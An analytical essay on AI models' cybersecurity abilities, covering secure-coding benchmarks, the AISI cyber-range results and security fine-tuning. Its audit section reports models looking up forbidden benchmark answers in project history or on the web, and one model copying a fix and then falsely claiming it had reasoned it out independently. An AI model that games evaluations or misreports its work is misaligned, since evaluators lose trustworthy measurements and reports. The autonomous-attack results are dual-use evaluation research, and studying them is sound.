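Veracode, another security company, has repeated a simpler test since July 2025. Models are given no security instructions and write code for 80 tasks in four programming languages, which Veracode checks for four kinds of flaw. The average pass rate rose only from 55% to 56% in the first year, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). In October 2026 it reached 62%, which Veracode (2026) called the first meaningful gain.

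The best models have improved less than the average. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol now lead with 73%, one percentage point above the 72% that Veracode (2025) reported for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier, although Veracode's announcement gives the previous high as 68%.

Vonk (2026) points out in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that nearly all of the average gain came from one kind of flaw. Between July and October, the pass rate rose from 87% to 87.4% for weak cryptography, from 83% to 83.7% for SQL injection and from 15% to 18% for cross-site scripting. The average rose by 6 points, so the fourth kind, log injection, must have improved much more.

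The large differences between types of flaw may arise because imitating common code prevents some flaws better than others. SQL injection lets a visitor's input act as a command to the database. Programming libraries offer a standard safe way to write database queries, and public code is full of it, so a model can avoid the flaw just by imitating common code. Cross-site scripting lets one visitor's input run as code in another visitor's browser. The right protection depends on where in the page the input ends up, so imitation is less likely to be enough. If this explanation is right, a high score on SQL injection reflects recall of safe code patterns more than an understanding of attacks.

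Veracode's results can't show whether security keeps pace with functional correctness, because its only other measure is whether the code has valid syntax. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports that more than 95% of the code does, but such code may still fail to do its job. *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (Trent, 2026) summarizes a rough comparison by type of model from the July results. Models specialized for coding averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%. Reasoning models did slightly better than the rest, at 56% against 51%, and larger models had no meaningful advantage.

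### What a reminder changes

Endor Labs tells models to follow security best practices, and Zhao and colleagues' standard prompt reminds them to consider security. Models therefore got their low SusVibes scores with a plain security reminder in the prompt.

Zhao and colleagues also tried giving Claude Sonnet 4 more help. In one version, the model chose the likely weaknesses from a list of CWE types before writing the code. In the other, they told it which type to avoid.

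| Instruction | Functional score | Secure score | Share of working programs that are secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Model names the likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Researchers name the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

The number of secure solutions rose from 22 to 27 with the model's own list and to 28 with the researchers' hint. Because the model attempted each task only once, chance could explain an increase of five or six. The model's own list also reduced the number of working solutions from 106 to 93. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model may have focused too much on security and neglected parts of the requested feature.

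A reminder also adds little when the model only has to choose between two versions of a function. *TOSSS* (Damie, Ertan and colleagues, 2026) showed 14 models the code from before and after a published security fix and asked which they preferred. Each model saw 500 pairs in C or C++ and 500 in Java, in random order. Asking explicitly for the more secure version raised the average share of correct choices from 75.6% to 77.7% for C and C++, and from 74.0% to 77.0% for Java. With this hint, Codestral, a coding model, fell from 68.0% to 60.8% on C and C++.

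### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

A model that omits the ownership check from the gym's page may not know that such checks are necessary, or it may know but not think of them while building the page.

Claude Opus 4.6 preferred the secure version in 86.4% of the C and C++ pairs in TOSSS without any mention of security, yet only 13% of its working SusVibes programs were secure. This suggests that a lot of knowledge goes unused, though the contrast is weaker than the two scores imply. Guessing would score 50% on TOSSS, and a fix often adds a visible check, so a model could choose correctly just by preferring the more careful-looking version. The model may also have seen the pairs in training, since they come from public CVE fixes. SusVibes consists entirely of places where somebody made a mistake.

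Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.3% on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), where the stated task is to find and patch security bugs, but its secure score on SusVibes was 20.1%. The tasks differ in other ways, so the 56-point gap doesn't measure unused knowledge, but some of it probably comes from the model being told to look for a flaw on CyberBench.

A model can also use more or less of its knowledge when only the harness changes. Claude Fable 5 had a secure score of 19.0% in Claude Code (Compagna, 2026) and 29% in Cursor (Endor Labs). Part of the difference probably came from time limits, though, because Fable 5 ran out of time unusually often in Claude Code.

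Zhao and colleagues' experiment with lists of weaknesses points to a third possibility. Claude Sonnet 4 chose about seven CWE types per task from a list of 79, so random choices would include the right type about 9% of the time. Among solutions that worked but were insecure, its lists contained 56% of the right types. The model had therefore often named the weakness in advance but failed to prevent it. One reason may be that a CWE type can be very broad. Knowing that a task involves "information exposure" doesn't mean knowing that a fast response can reveal a username.

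The most direct test would have a model review its own insecure programs in a new conversation, where it doesn't know who wrote them. The researchers would give it progressively more help:

- If the model finds the flaw when asked only for a general code review, it had the knowledge and didn't apply it while writing.
- If it finds the flaw only when asked about security, it had the knowledge but needed a cue.
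- If it misses the flaw even when told which type to look for, it probably lacks the knowledge or can't apply it to this program.

The model should also review a corrected copy of each program, as in the paired tests of vulnerability detection. Evaluators could then ask it to repair the flaws it found, to test whether it can fix flaws as well as recognize them.

If models lack the security knowledge, general training hasn't supplied it, and a developer would need to add security data. If they have the knowledge but don't use it, a low secure-coding score understates what general training has taught them. Such a model might be much better at finding or exploiting flaws in other people's code than at avoiding flaws in its own. Reinforcement learning could contribute to the problem, because when the automatic check runs only functional tests, the model gets no reward for writing the line that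 protects the other members' receipts.

But unused knowledge doesn't establish transfer, because the model could have learned about ownership checks from a security guide. Results from models specialized for coding don't settle the question either. Damie and colleagues note that both coding models they tested ranked among the bottom four on TOSSS, and suggest that such models' training may prioritize working code over security. Yet Codestral, a coding model, beat Mistral Large, a general model from the same company, by 20 points on C and C++. A fair test would compare two copies of the same model, one of which had extra training on programming.

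One task that Fable 5.1 solved looks more like transfer. Vyper, a programming language for smart contracts, had a flaw in how it copied a list onto itself. It recorded the list's new length before it had finished copying the contents, which defeated a later safety check. Fable 5.1 spent about 90 turns reading the code, then wrote a version that copied the contents first. Its code scored only 0.27 for similarity to the official fix, where 1 means identical. Putting two operations in the right order is an ordinary programming skill, but the flaw has been public since 2023, so the model could have remembered the idea behind the fix and written its own version.

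### Endor Labs' audit of recovered fixes

Every SusVibes task has a published answer, which is the project's own fix. Endor Labs' instructions forbid models from looking for it in the project's history or on the web, or recovering it in any other way. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, June 2026) reported 182 confirmed violations across 17 combinations of model and harness. Roughly one attempt in twenty involved a recovered fix.

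| Where the fix came from | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| The model's memory of its training data | 137 |
| The project's history or the web | 39 |
| A fixed copy already on the test machine | 6 |

Claude Code, running either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, accounted for 35 of the 39 cases involving history or the web. A stricter harness can prevent these cases. Codex, for example, restricts the model to one folder and a list of approved commands. Memory is much harder to control. Compagna acknowledges that programmers legitimately rely on memory in normal work, but it is a problem here because the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can work out a secure solution.

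There is often strong evidence that a model remembered the published fix. Some models reproduced comments hundreds of characters long from the official fix, or included the vulnerability's CVE number, though neither appeared in the task. Evertz and colleagues had found no such copying when they asked seven models to complete text from a different set of vulnerabilities. That result evidently doesn't hold for these newer models, which were also working inside the real projects.

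One of the six cases with a fixed copy shows the risk of relying on a model's own explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 found a corrected version of a library on the test machine and copied the relevant function character for character. It then wrote that this copy "confirms the implementation I'd reasoned out independently", but the log contained no earlier draft or idea of that implementation.

The audit probably misses some recall, because it depends on distinctive text. If a model remembers how a fix works but writes it differently, the audit is unlikely to detect it. In September, Compagna reported that 12 of Fable 5.1's 17 confirmed violations were partial cases of this kind, where the model began with the structure of the official fix and then wrote something different. GPT-6 Astra had no confirmed violations, after a review cleared all 16 of its suspicious solutions. Astra didn't visibly copy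 the fixes, but it may still have remembered them. The audit could also wrongly confirm a violation, since a language model makes the final decision on each suspicious case.

### How much memory adds to the secure score

Endor Labs now publishes scores with and without the remembered solutions. Converting its percentages back to numbers of tasks makes it possible to calculate a third score, which excludes the remembered tasks entirely.

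| Secure score in Claude Code | Remembered solutions count as passes | They count as failures | Those tasks are left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 32.4% | 39.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.3% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 31.8% | 19.6% | 23.5% |

Opus 5 leads by 5 points in the first column and trails by 5 in the second. Counting remembered solutions as failures is too harsh a measure of ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks anyway. Leaving them out makes the two models practically equal, although they are then scored on slightly different sets of tasks. If the audit caught every case, Opus 5 would score between 32.4% and 46.4% without remembered solutions.

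Remembering the published fix seems to help more with security than with function. Endor Labs attributed 33 of Opus 5's working solutions to recovered fixes, and 25 of those (76%) were secure. Of its other 132 working solutions, 58 (44%) were secure. We would expect this, since a model that remembers the corrected code gets the security fix along with the rest. But the audit may exaggerate the difference, because it checks for resemblance to the official fix, and secure solutions are more likely to resemble it.

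### Naming the file without seeing the project

A test from general bug fixing could detect memorization without relying on copied comments. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2026), Liang, Garg and Moghaddam studied SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark in which models fix reported bugs in open-source projects. They gave models only the text of a bug report and asked for the path of the faulty file. The highest accuracy was 76% on the benchmark and 53% on projects outside it.

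The 23-point gap between these figures suggests that the models remember some fixes, but it doesn't measure how much they remember. Bug reports often hint at the right file, which helps explain why models did so well on the other projects. The benchmark's projects may also be better known, and a model that has read a lot about a project will know how its files are arranged without remembering any particular bug.

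A second test asked models to reproduce the function itself from the bug report and the surrounding file. On SWE-bench, up to 35% of the five-word sequences in their answers matched the original (a "word" here is a small unit of code), compared with at most 18% on other benchmarks. Renaming variables, as in the perturbation tests of vulnerability detection, also addresses memorization by making remembered code harder to recognize.

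For security fixes, the file test could keep the project constant and vary only the date:

1. Choose well-known projects and collect security fixes from before and after the model's knowledge cutoff.
2. Keep only fixes to files that existed well before the cutoff, so the model has had a chance to learn where every file is.
3. Remove file names, function names and CVE numbers from the public descriptions.
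4. Ask the model, without tools, which file each fix changed.

Suppose a model names the right file for 70% of the older fixes and 50% of the newer ones. Knowledge of the project and good guesses would explain the 50%, because a description of a login problem suggests a file about logins whether the fix is old or new. The 20-point difference would estimate how much the model remembers about the fixes themselves, if the descriptions are equally informative. The test doesn't require running any code, so it could use thousands of fixes. With 1,000 in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 points.

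Public training data contains both flawed code and the later fixes, so a model asked to rebuild a feature may reproduce the original mistake. Memorization would then lower its secure score, and Endor Labs' audit would not detect this because it looks for copies of the fix. The function test could show which version the model has memorized.

Neither test shows how much a remembered fix helps a model write secure code. To measure this, researchers could add SusVibes tasks based on flaws published after the cutoff. Zhao and colleagues designed their largely automatic method to allow such additions. Researchers could then compare secure scores on old and new tasks, separately for files the model could name and files it couldn't. If remembering the fix helps, the advantage on old tasks should be larger for files the model could name.

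## Simulated attacks on whole networks

Most of the tests so far involve one program at a time. Someone who wants to steal a company's research has to get through a whole network, and breaking into one computer may not be enough. Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out such an attack from start to finish.

A contestant in a capture-the-flag task knows that the program has a flaw and that exploiting it ends the task. In a range, the model has to decide which of many computers to work on. It has to notice when an approach has failed and try another, and it may need to use something it learned on one computer hours later on another. A model can be good at every separate step and still never finish. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said it built ranges because even expert-level puzzles test skills in isolation, while real attacks chain dozens of steps over hours, days or weeks.

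*Bounty Hunter* (December 2025), a paper on automating simulated attacks on whole networks, concluded that language models still struggle to keep track of what each action requires and what it changes, which limits attacks without human help. About four months later, this conclusion no longer held.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first company range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from a first look around the network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on the computers that run industrial equipment. In both, the model starts with access to the network.

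| Range | Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |

As with exploits, counting only complete successes can exaggerate the gap between Opus 4.6 and the early Mythos Preview. The average number of completed steps, 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview, suggests a smaller one. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that a run ends at the first failure. A model that passes each step with probability p then completes this many steps on average:

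average steps = p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p)

Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies that p, the chance of completing each step, is about 95.3%, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 implies about 97.6%. On these assumptions, halving the failure rate per step, from 4.7% to 2.4%, is enough to explain the difference. The same rates predict about two completed runs in ten for Opus 4.6 and four or five for Mythos Preview. Both models completed slightly fewer, perhaps by chance or because the last steps are harder than the first. Either a general gain in reliability or security training could halve the failure rate.

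The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones could be due to chance. If both versions were equally good, a gap of at least three runs in ten would appear about a quarter of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. The early version got stuck there among the range's ordinary office computers, so its failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

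Results also depend on how much compute the model may use. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times its limit for the shorter tasks it uses to estimate time horizons. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit, and AISI expects that it would have progressed further with a larger budget.

These early ranges were also easy targets because they had no active defenders or defensive software, and they did not penalize a model for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

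### A network with no planted route

The Last Ones also contains a route that its designers put there for models to find. A model that has practised on many security puzzles might do well by guessing what a designer would have left for it and ignoring everything that looks normal. The weaknesses of a real network are mostly accidents, and some parts of it may not have any, so this guessing may help less there.

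Zero Energy, the hardest range from the AI Security Institute (AISI), has no planted attack route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with SpecterOps, a US security company. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's authority on computer security, helped review the design.

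AISI gave the models one objective, to gain administrator control of the Windows computers in the company's research division. They had a connection to the network but no login details and no internet access. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the typical times and costs from AISI's technical report:

| Model | Completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
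| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the limit on The Last Ones. The five hours reported in some headlines, including Constantin's (2026) *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, was the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) criticizes coverage that compared these five hours with the five months spent building the network, since building a network and attacking it are different jobs.

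AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer. It describes the range as significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say by how much, so the results don't give a rate of progress.

Without a planted route, a model's failure is hard to interpret because there may be no route to find. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy were ambiguous in this way until the Astra models succeeded, which showed that a route existed. AISI points out that Sol might still have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

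The 23 successes are strong evidence that the Astra models can reliably and successfully attack this network, but much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 23 were on this one. Two runs on each of ten different networks would better measure how general the skill is.

### What Zero Energy lacked

AISI misconfigured the range's router, so the models could reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the computers that face the outside world. The models had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively began as attackers who already had a foothold. The results are therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

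The mistake means that the network the models beat was weaker than the one the experts had reviewed. The objection about planted routes still doesn't apply, because nobody left the mistake as a clue and real networks contain similar errors.

Zero Energy ran automated protection on its computers, yet no person or AI system responded to alarms. Zorz lists several other limitations from the technical report:

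- AISI disabled the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with attacks.
- One group of Windows protections was off because it worked badly with the range's virtual machines.
- The software updates dated from before September 2026.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or accumulated old equipment.
- The objective was narrow. The models didn't have to avoid detection, keep their access or do any damage.

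A small network also offers fewer ways in, so it is not easier to attack in every respect. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance might improve them.

AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate the models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework. Under that framework, a model reaches this level if it can either develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is evidence that the models meet the second criterion. The strength of that evidence depends on whether a network counts as hardened when it has an unsecured internal access point and nobody responds to its security alerts.

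### Imitating a particular attacker

Some evidence about attacks on defended networks comes from research on adversary emulation, an exercise that reproduces the known methods of a particular group of attackers. Companies sometimes use it to find out whether they would notice or stop that group. An attacker can use any method that works, but an emulation must keep to methods the group would use. It may therefore succeed even if the defenders block it, and it fails if it uses other methods, however effective they are.

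Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation*, had four models turn reports of real incidents into exercises. The 11 reports, dated 2020 to 2024, came from a South Korean government agency and averaged about 41 pages. Each model also received a description of the test network and wrote the attack as a series of steps, which separate software ran.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. After corrections, 84% of its steps ran, though a step can run without achieving what the original attacker achieved. About 74% of the methods in its exercises matched the reports, but the exercises covered only 52% of the methods the reports described, for an F1 score of 60.5%.

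Recovery from failure made a large difference. When a step failed, the software sorted the failure into one of four types and returned it to the model, up to three times:

- a badly written command
- a missing permission or a failed earlier step
- a missing file or connection
- a timeout

This raised the share of steps that ran by 15 to 17 percentage points for all four models. On ten reports from another collection, it raised the best system's share from 33% to 65%. Programmers deal with all four types of failure in ordinary work, so this part of an attack probably depends heavily on general programming skill.

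In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five hacking groups linked to the Russian, Chinese and North Korean states. The attacks ran live on two practice networks, one modeled on a technology company and the other on a healthcare provider and a government agency. An AI defender had a 30-minute head start to secure the network. The defender was also Opus 4.6 in half of the 20 runs. In the other half, it was a much smaller model from Alias Robotics, the security company where most of the researchers work.

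The attacker broke into the company network in all ten runs. On the other network, which kept its parts strictly separated, the defender held off the attacker or reached a stalemate in all ten runs. The company network had about 20 computers, and the attacker took over an average of 4.6 of them when Opus 4.6 was defending and 9.8 when the smaller model was.

So an active defender can limit the damage to a badly arranged network but still fail to protect it. This doesn't show how GPT-6.2 Astra would have done if someone had been defending Zero Energy. Opus 4.6 never finished even The Last Ones, so its failure on the stricter network is weak evidence of what newer models can do.

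The imitations were partial. On the company network, 55% to 80% of the attacker's methods, depending on the group, appeared in that group's public profile. Balassone and colleagues argue that analysts could mistake such an attack for the real group's work, which would undermine identifying attackers by their methods. The percentages are not enough to establish this, because well-known groups share many methods and a run might match the profiles of the other four groups almost as well. The study would also need to report how closely each run matched those other profiles.

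Other results make it less likely that an imitation would be mistaken for the real group. All five imitations began with the same moves, and none attempted the concealment that several of the real groups are known for. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, the attacker took over the same piece of defensive software, which none of the profiles mentions.

Neither study shows much of what a model has learned about security. Choi and colleagues gave the models the incident reports, and Balassone and colleagues put a summary of each group's methods in the prompt. The models needed to follow these documents and adapt them to a new network, but didn't need to remember how any group behaves.

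### Separate skills and whole operations

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on both short tasks and whole operations, so the gains on each can be compared. Atomic Challenges has 22 short, well-defined tasks. CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios in which a model must plan an operation, adapt, and recover when something fails.

| Average success | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
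| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. Its success rate, averaged across those nine scenarios, was about two thirds.

Success on whole operations more than doubled, while the separate skills improved by at most 15 points. Astra may have improved mainly at planning and recovery, which would support transfer, since long programming tasks exercise the same abilities. But Sol was already close to the maximum on two kinds of short task, so those scores could not rise much. Small gains also compound over a long operation, as they do on The Last Ones. If an operation has eight equally hard steps, raising success on each from 85% to 94% raises overall success from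 27% to about 60%.

Astra was no better than Sol at avoiding detection. Of the skills compared here, this is the only one that hardly matters in AISI's tests, because nobody in the range responds to alarms. The gap between the two models may be smaller if a future version of Zero Energy includes active defenders.

### How much of this is transfer?

Item recall can explain very little of the models' success on Zero Energy, because AISI had not published the range when it tested them. This reasoning won't apply to future models tested on The Last Ones, because AISI has described that range in a paper.

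A model's training data might still have covered flaws in the ordinary commercial software that the range uses. This seems unlikely to have helped GPT-6 Astra much, because its knowledge cutoff is April 30, 2026, and software updated during the summer would probably have included fixes for most of the flaws in its training data. GPT-6.2 Astra is newer and may have a later cutoff. Neither model could look anything up, because internet access was off.

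It is harder to rule out that a model has practiced on similar networks. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios that customers can run in many copies at once to evaluate AI. A developer could also train models on ranges like these, and the models might then learn how such networks are usually arranged. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained its models on SpecterOps' ranges. Familiarity is also less useful because no route was planted, so a model can't benefit from knowing where a particular designer tends to hide things.

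That leaves pattern recall, general security knowledge, security training and transfer. Attackers and defenders have written a great deal about Windows company networks, so a model could get far by recombining well-documented methods. AISI thinks the Astra models went beyond this and carried out "original and experimental security research". It reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

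This is good evidence against the simplest form of pattern recall, in which the model tries known methods until one succeeds. We would also expect it from transfer, because any difficult programming job involves forming hypotheses and repairing tools. But a model's experiments can also depend on memory, because it needs a reason to suspect one part of a network rather than another, and it may have learned what to suspect from published attacks. AISI's description shows that the models could fill gaps in what they knew, but not how large those gaps were.

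Security training could account for the same behavior. A model rewarded for completing attacks in practice networks would learn to keep experimenting when known methods fail. OpenAI has said that it trains models on security, but it has not disclosed which tasks it used for the Astra models or how many involved whole networks. Sol completed no runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all of them, but the improvement could come from general training, new security tasks or both. GPT-6.2 Astra needed 64% less time and 61% less money than GPT-6 Astra, but this doesn't show which cause was responsible, since either could make a model more efficient.

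The case for transfer is strongest for the parts of an attack that resemble other long computer tasks, such as planning, fixing failed commands and keeping track of results over many hours. It is weakest for knowing which vulnerabilities to look for.

AISI or another evaluator could test that second part by building a range around an invented system for logins and permissions. The model would receive the system's manual, but there would be no published attacks on the system. A second range would use standard Windows software, with the same kinds of weaknesses and, as far as experts could judge, the same difficulty. A model that relies mainly on documented attacks should do much worse on the invented system. If it did equally well on both, it could not have depended on remembering attacks on Windows, though security training on other systems might still have taught it where to look.

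## What security-specific training adds

Testing a model before and after security training is one direct way to learn what the training adds. Researchers have done this with small open models, and OpenAI has done it with some of the most capable models available.

### Practice on simulated competitions

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, trained eight open models to solve capture-the-flag tasks. They had thousands of public write-ups from past contests, but contests usually shut down their challenges when they end, so a model could not practise on the originals. The researchers therefore had a language model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, act out each contest:

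1. One copy played the contestant. It saw only what a real contestant would see, and it typed commands.
2. Another copy played the computer and made up a plausible response to each command. It had the write-up and the flag, and it could give a short hint if the contestant was stuck.
3. The researchers kept the transcript if the contestant recovered the right flag and the transcript passed checks on its format and its agreement with the write-up.

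The training data came from 6,188 write-ups of 4,610 challenges, which yielded 9,464 transcripts short enough to train on. It excluded write-ups from the competitions that supplied the test challenges. After fine-tuning on the transcripts, each model attempted each of 323 challenges once: 91 at high-school level (InterCode-CTF), 192 at university level (NYU-CTF) and 40 at professional level (Cybench).

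Two of the eight models, both called SWE-agent-LM, had already been trained specifically for software engineering. The table compares them with general models of the same size and also includes the highest-scoring model.

| Model | Parameters | Solved before security training | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct (general) | 7 billion | 10.8% | 16.8% |
| SWE-agent-LM (software engineering) | 7 billion | 0% | 16.7% |
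| Qwen2.5-Instruct (general) | 32 billion | 23.2% | 27.9% |
| SWE-agent-LM (software engineering) | 32 billion | 12.7% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3 (general) | 32 billion | 22.0% | 33.4% |

All eight models improved with the security training. Before it, the software-engineering models did much worse than the general ones, but this does not necessarily mean that programming skill fails to transfer to security.

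The table can't show that software-engineering training lowered SWE-agent-LM's score, because the main results do not include the model it was built from. That model is Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, a version of Qwen2.5 for programming. Qwen2.5-Instruct is a related model, but it may perform differently from Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct on these challenges.

Narrow training may also have damaged the models in a way that has little to do with security. The smaller SWE-agent-LM solved none of the high-school puzzles, while its general counterpart solved 34%. A model that fails every easy puzzle probably can't operate the harness, perhaps because it has learned to work in only one format.

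The scores after security training support this explanation. Both SWE-agent-LM models almost caught up with their general counterparts, and the larger one solved 85 challenges to its counterpart's 90. They are unlikely to have learned far more about security than the general models did from the same transcripts. More likely, training on the transcripts restored their ability to work in the harness, which let them use security knowledge they already had.

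There is still no sign of transfer from the software-engineering practice. If fixing bugs had built skills that help with security, the SWE-agent-LM models should have outperformed the comparison models once they could use the harness, but they only matched them. This is modest evidence against transfer from narrow practice in small models. It is weak evidence about large models, whose programming practice is much broader and mixed with everything else they learn.

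It is unclear how much of the gain from the transcripts came from their security content. The transcripts used the exact command format of the harness Zhuo and colleagues used for testing, so every model got practice with the harness as well as with security. They also came from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3-0324. The best of the trained models, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, ended up about level with DeepSeek, and some of what it learned may have been DeepSeek's general way of working through a problem. A useful control would be to train on DeepSeek transcripts in the same format about jobs unrelated to security, such as repairing a misconfigured server. If those raised the scores nearly as much, the security content would explain little of the gain.

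Zhuo and colleagues argue that their models learned fundamental patterns of security reasoning rather than memorizing particular solutions. The test competitions were left out of the training transcripts, so the models are unlikely to have learned those solutions from the transcripts. But the models studied thousands of other puzzles and could be recalling patterns from them, and the scores don't distinguish pattern recall from reasoning.

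### A small model that explains its verdicts

The case for specialized training is most explicit in research on detecting flaws. Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write out its reasoning about a piece of code, decide whether the code is vulnerable and name the CWE type. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Finding a flaw requires working out what a program could do. A model that outputs only a label tends to learn superficial clues instead.
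2. The best reasoning models are general-purpose, so they are large and expensive, and they spend much of that size on abilities such as image processing that don't help with this task.
3. General models may also lack knowledge of security principles, since models that are excellent at programming still miss many flaws.
4. A small model that learns to reason specifically about security could therefore do better at a lower cost.

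To train the small model, the researchers had two general reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, analyse both vulnerable and safe functions, including patched versions of the vulnerable ones. They discarded analyses with the wrong verdict. For types of flaw that the two models often got wrong, the researchers wrote guidance on what to look for and had the models try again. They then trained the small model on the remaining analyses.

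Nie and colleagues report that the resulting model outperforms conventional code-scanning tools and larger reasoning models, including commercial ones, on tests in Python, C, C++ and Java. After training on some types of flaw in Python and C/C++, it also recognized other types and flaws in Java. It generalized much better than the small classifiers that fell to near chance on BenchVul. Combined with a tool that looks up related functions, the model also found 15 zero-days in the current versions of five popular projects.

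It is less clear whether this supports the third step. General models wrote all of the analyses, so they evidently knew enough to reach the right verdict at least some of the time. The researchers then used the training data's labels to choose which analyses to keep. That makes the small model more reliable than a teacher that is sometimes wrong, but most of the reasoning was not new. The clearest addition of security knowledge was the guidance that the researchers wrote themselves.

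Nie and colleagues also infer that the trained model's ability to generalize came from the training and not from what it already knew, because the base model did poorly. But the base model was not a reasoning model, so the training taught it both to reason step by step and to apply that reasoning to security. It may have needed only the step-by-step reasoning to use knowledge it already had. Training a second copy of the base model on analyses of ordinary programming problems would show how much the security material added.

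The advantage over general models may also be temporary. The leading commercial reasoning models the paper names, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. In 2026, Dahiya and colleagues compared models on functions from VulnLLM-R's test set, and a general coding model almost matched their own specialized one.

Nie and colleagues chose fine-tuning over reinforcement learning partly because it needs less computing power. They also worried that a model rewarded only for the right verdict would get the reward without learning to analyse code. This problem is serious for yes-or-no questions, which a model can guess correctly about half the time, but smaller for exploits, because a guess will almost never produce one that works. A company that wants to use reinforcement learning for security therefore has a good reason to start with exploits.

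### ExploitGym

ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 software flaws that have already been patched. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley created it with OpenAI and other AI companies. The model receives a flaw and must turn it into a working exploit that runs code without permission. According to OpenAI, ExploitGym is easier than ExploitBench, which leaves more of the software's protections on and gives the model less information.

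General models from the same company can differ widely on this test. Claude Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases (17.5%), and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 15 (1.7%). Neither is a security version of the other, so the 16-point gap is a useful comparison for judging how much security versions add. However, Millidge hypothesizes that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on attacks, in which case the two models would also differ in security training.

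OpenAI offers approved defenders several security versions of its general models through a program called Daybreak. These versions refuse fewer requests than the general models do. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.5-Cyber on three tests, including SEC-bench Pro, in which models search complex software for flaws and demonstrate them. The last column of the table is the gain divided by the general model's failure rate.

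| Test | General model | Security version | Gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | GPT-5.5: 25.95% | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 39.5% | 13.6 points | 18% |
| SEC-bench Pro | GPT-5.5: 63.1% | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 69.8% | 6.7 points | 18% |
| CyberGym | GPT-5.5: 81.8% | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 85.6% | 3.8 points | 21% |
| ExploitGym | GPT-6 Astra: 42.4% | GPT-6 Cyber: 48.5% | 6.1 points | 11% |

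GPT-5.5-Cyber solved half again as many problems as GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym but only a twentieth more on CyberGym, so its gain looks concentrated in building exploits. Measured by the share of GPT-5.5's failures that it solved, however, the gain is about the same everywhere, at roughly one in five. Neither measure is obviously right, so a claim that security training helps mainly with exploits would need tests on which the general model starts from a similar score.

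The last row is less certain than the others. A model with more time can try more approaches, so the 6.1 points measure the effect of training only if both GPT-6 models had the same time limit. If they did, the gain is probably larger than chance would produce. With 898 flaws, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.6 points if the two runs are treated as independent, and it should be smaller for two models tested on the same flaws.

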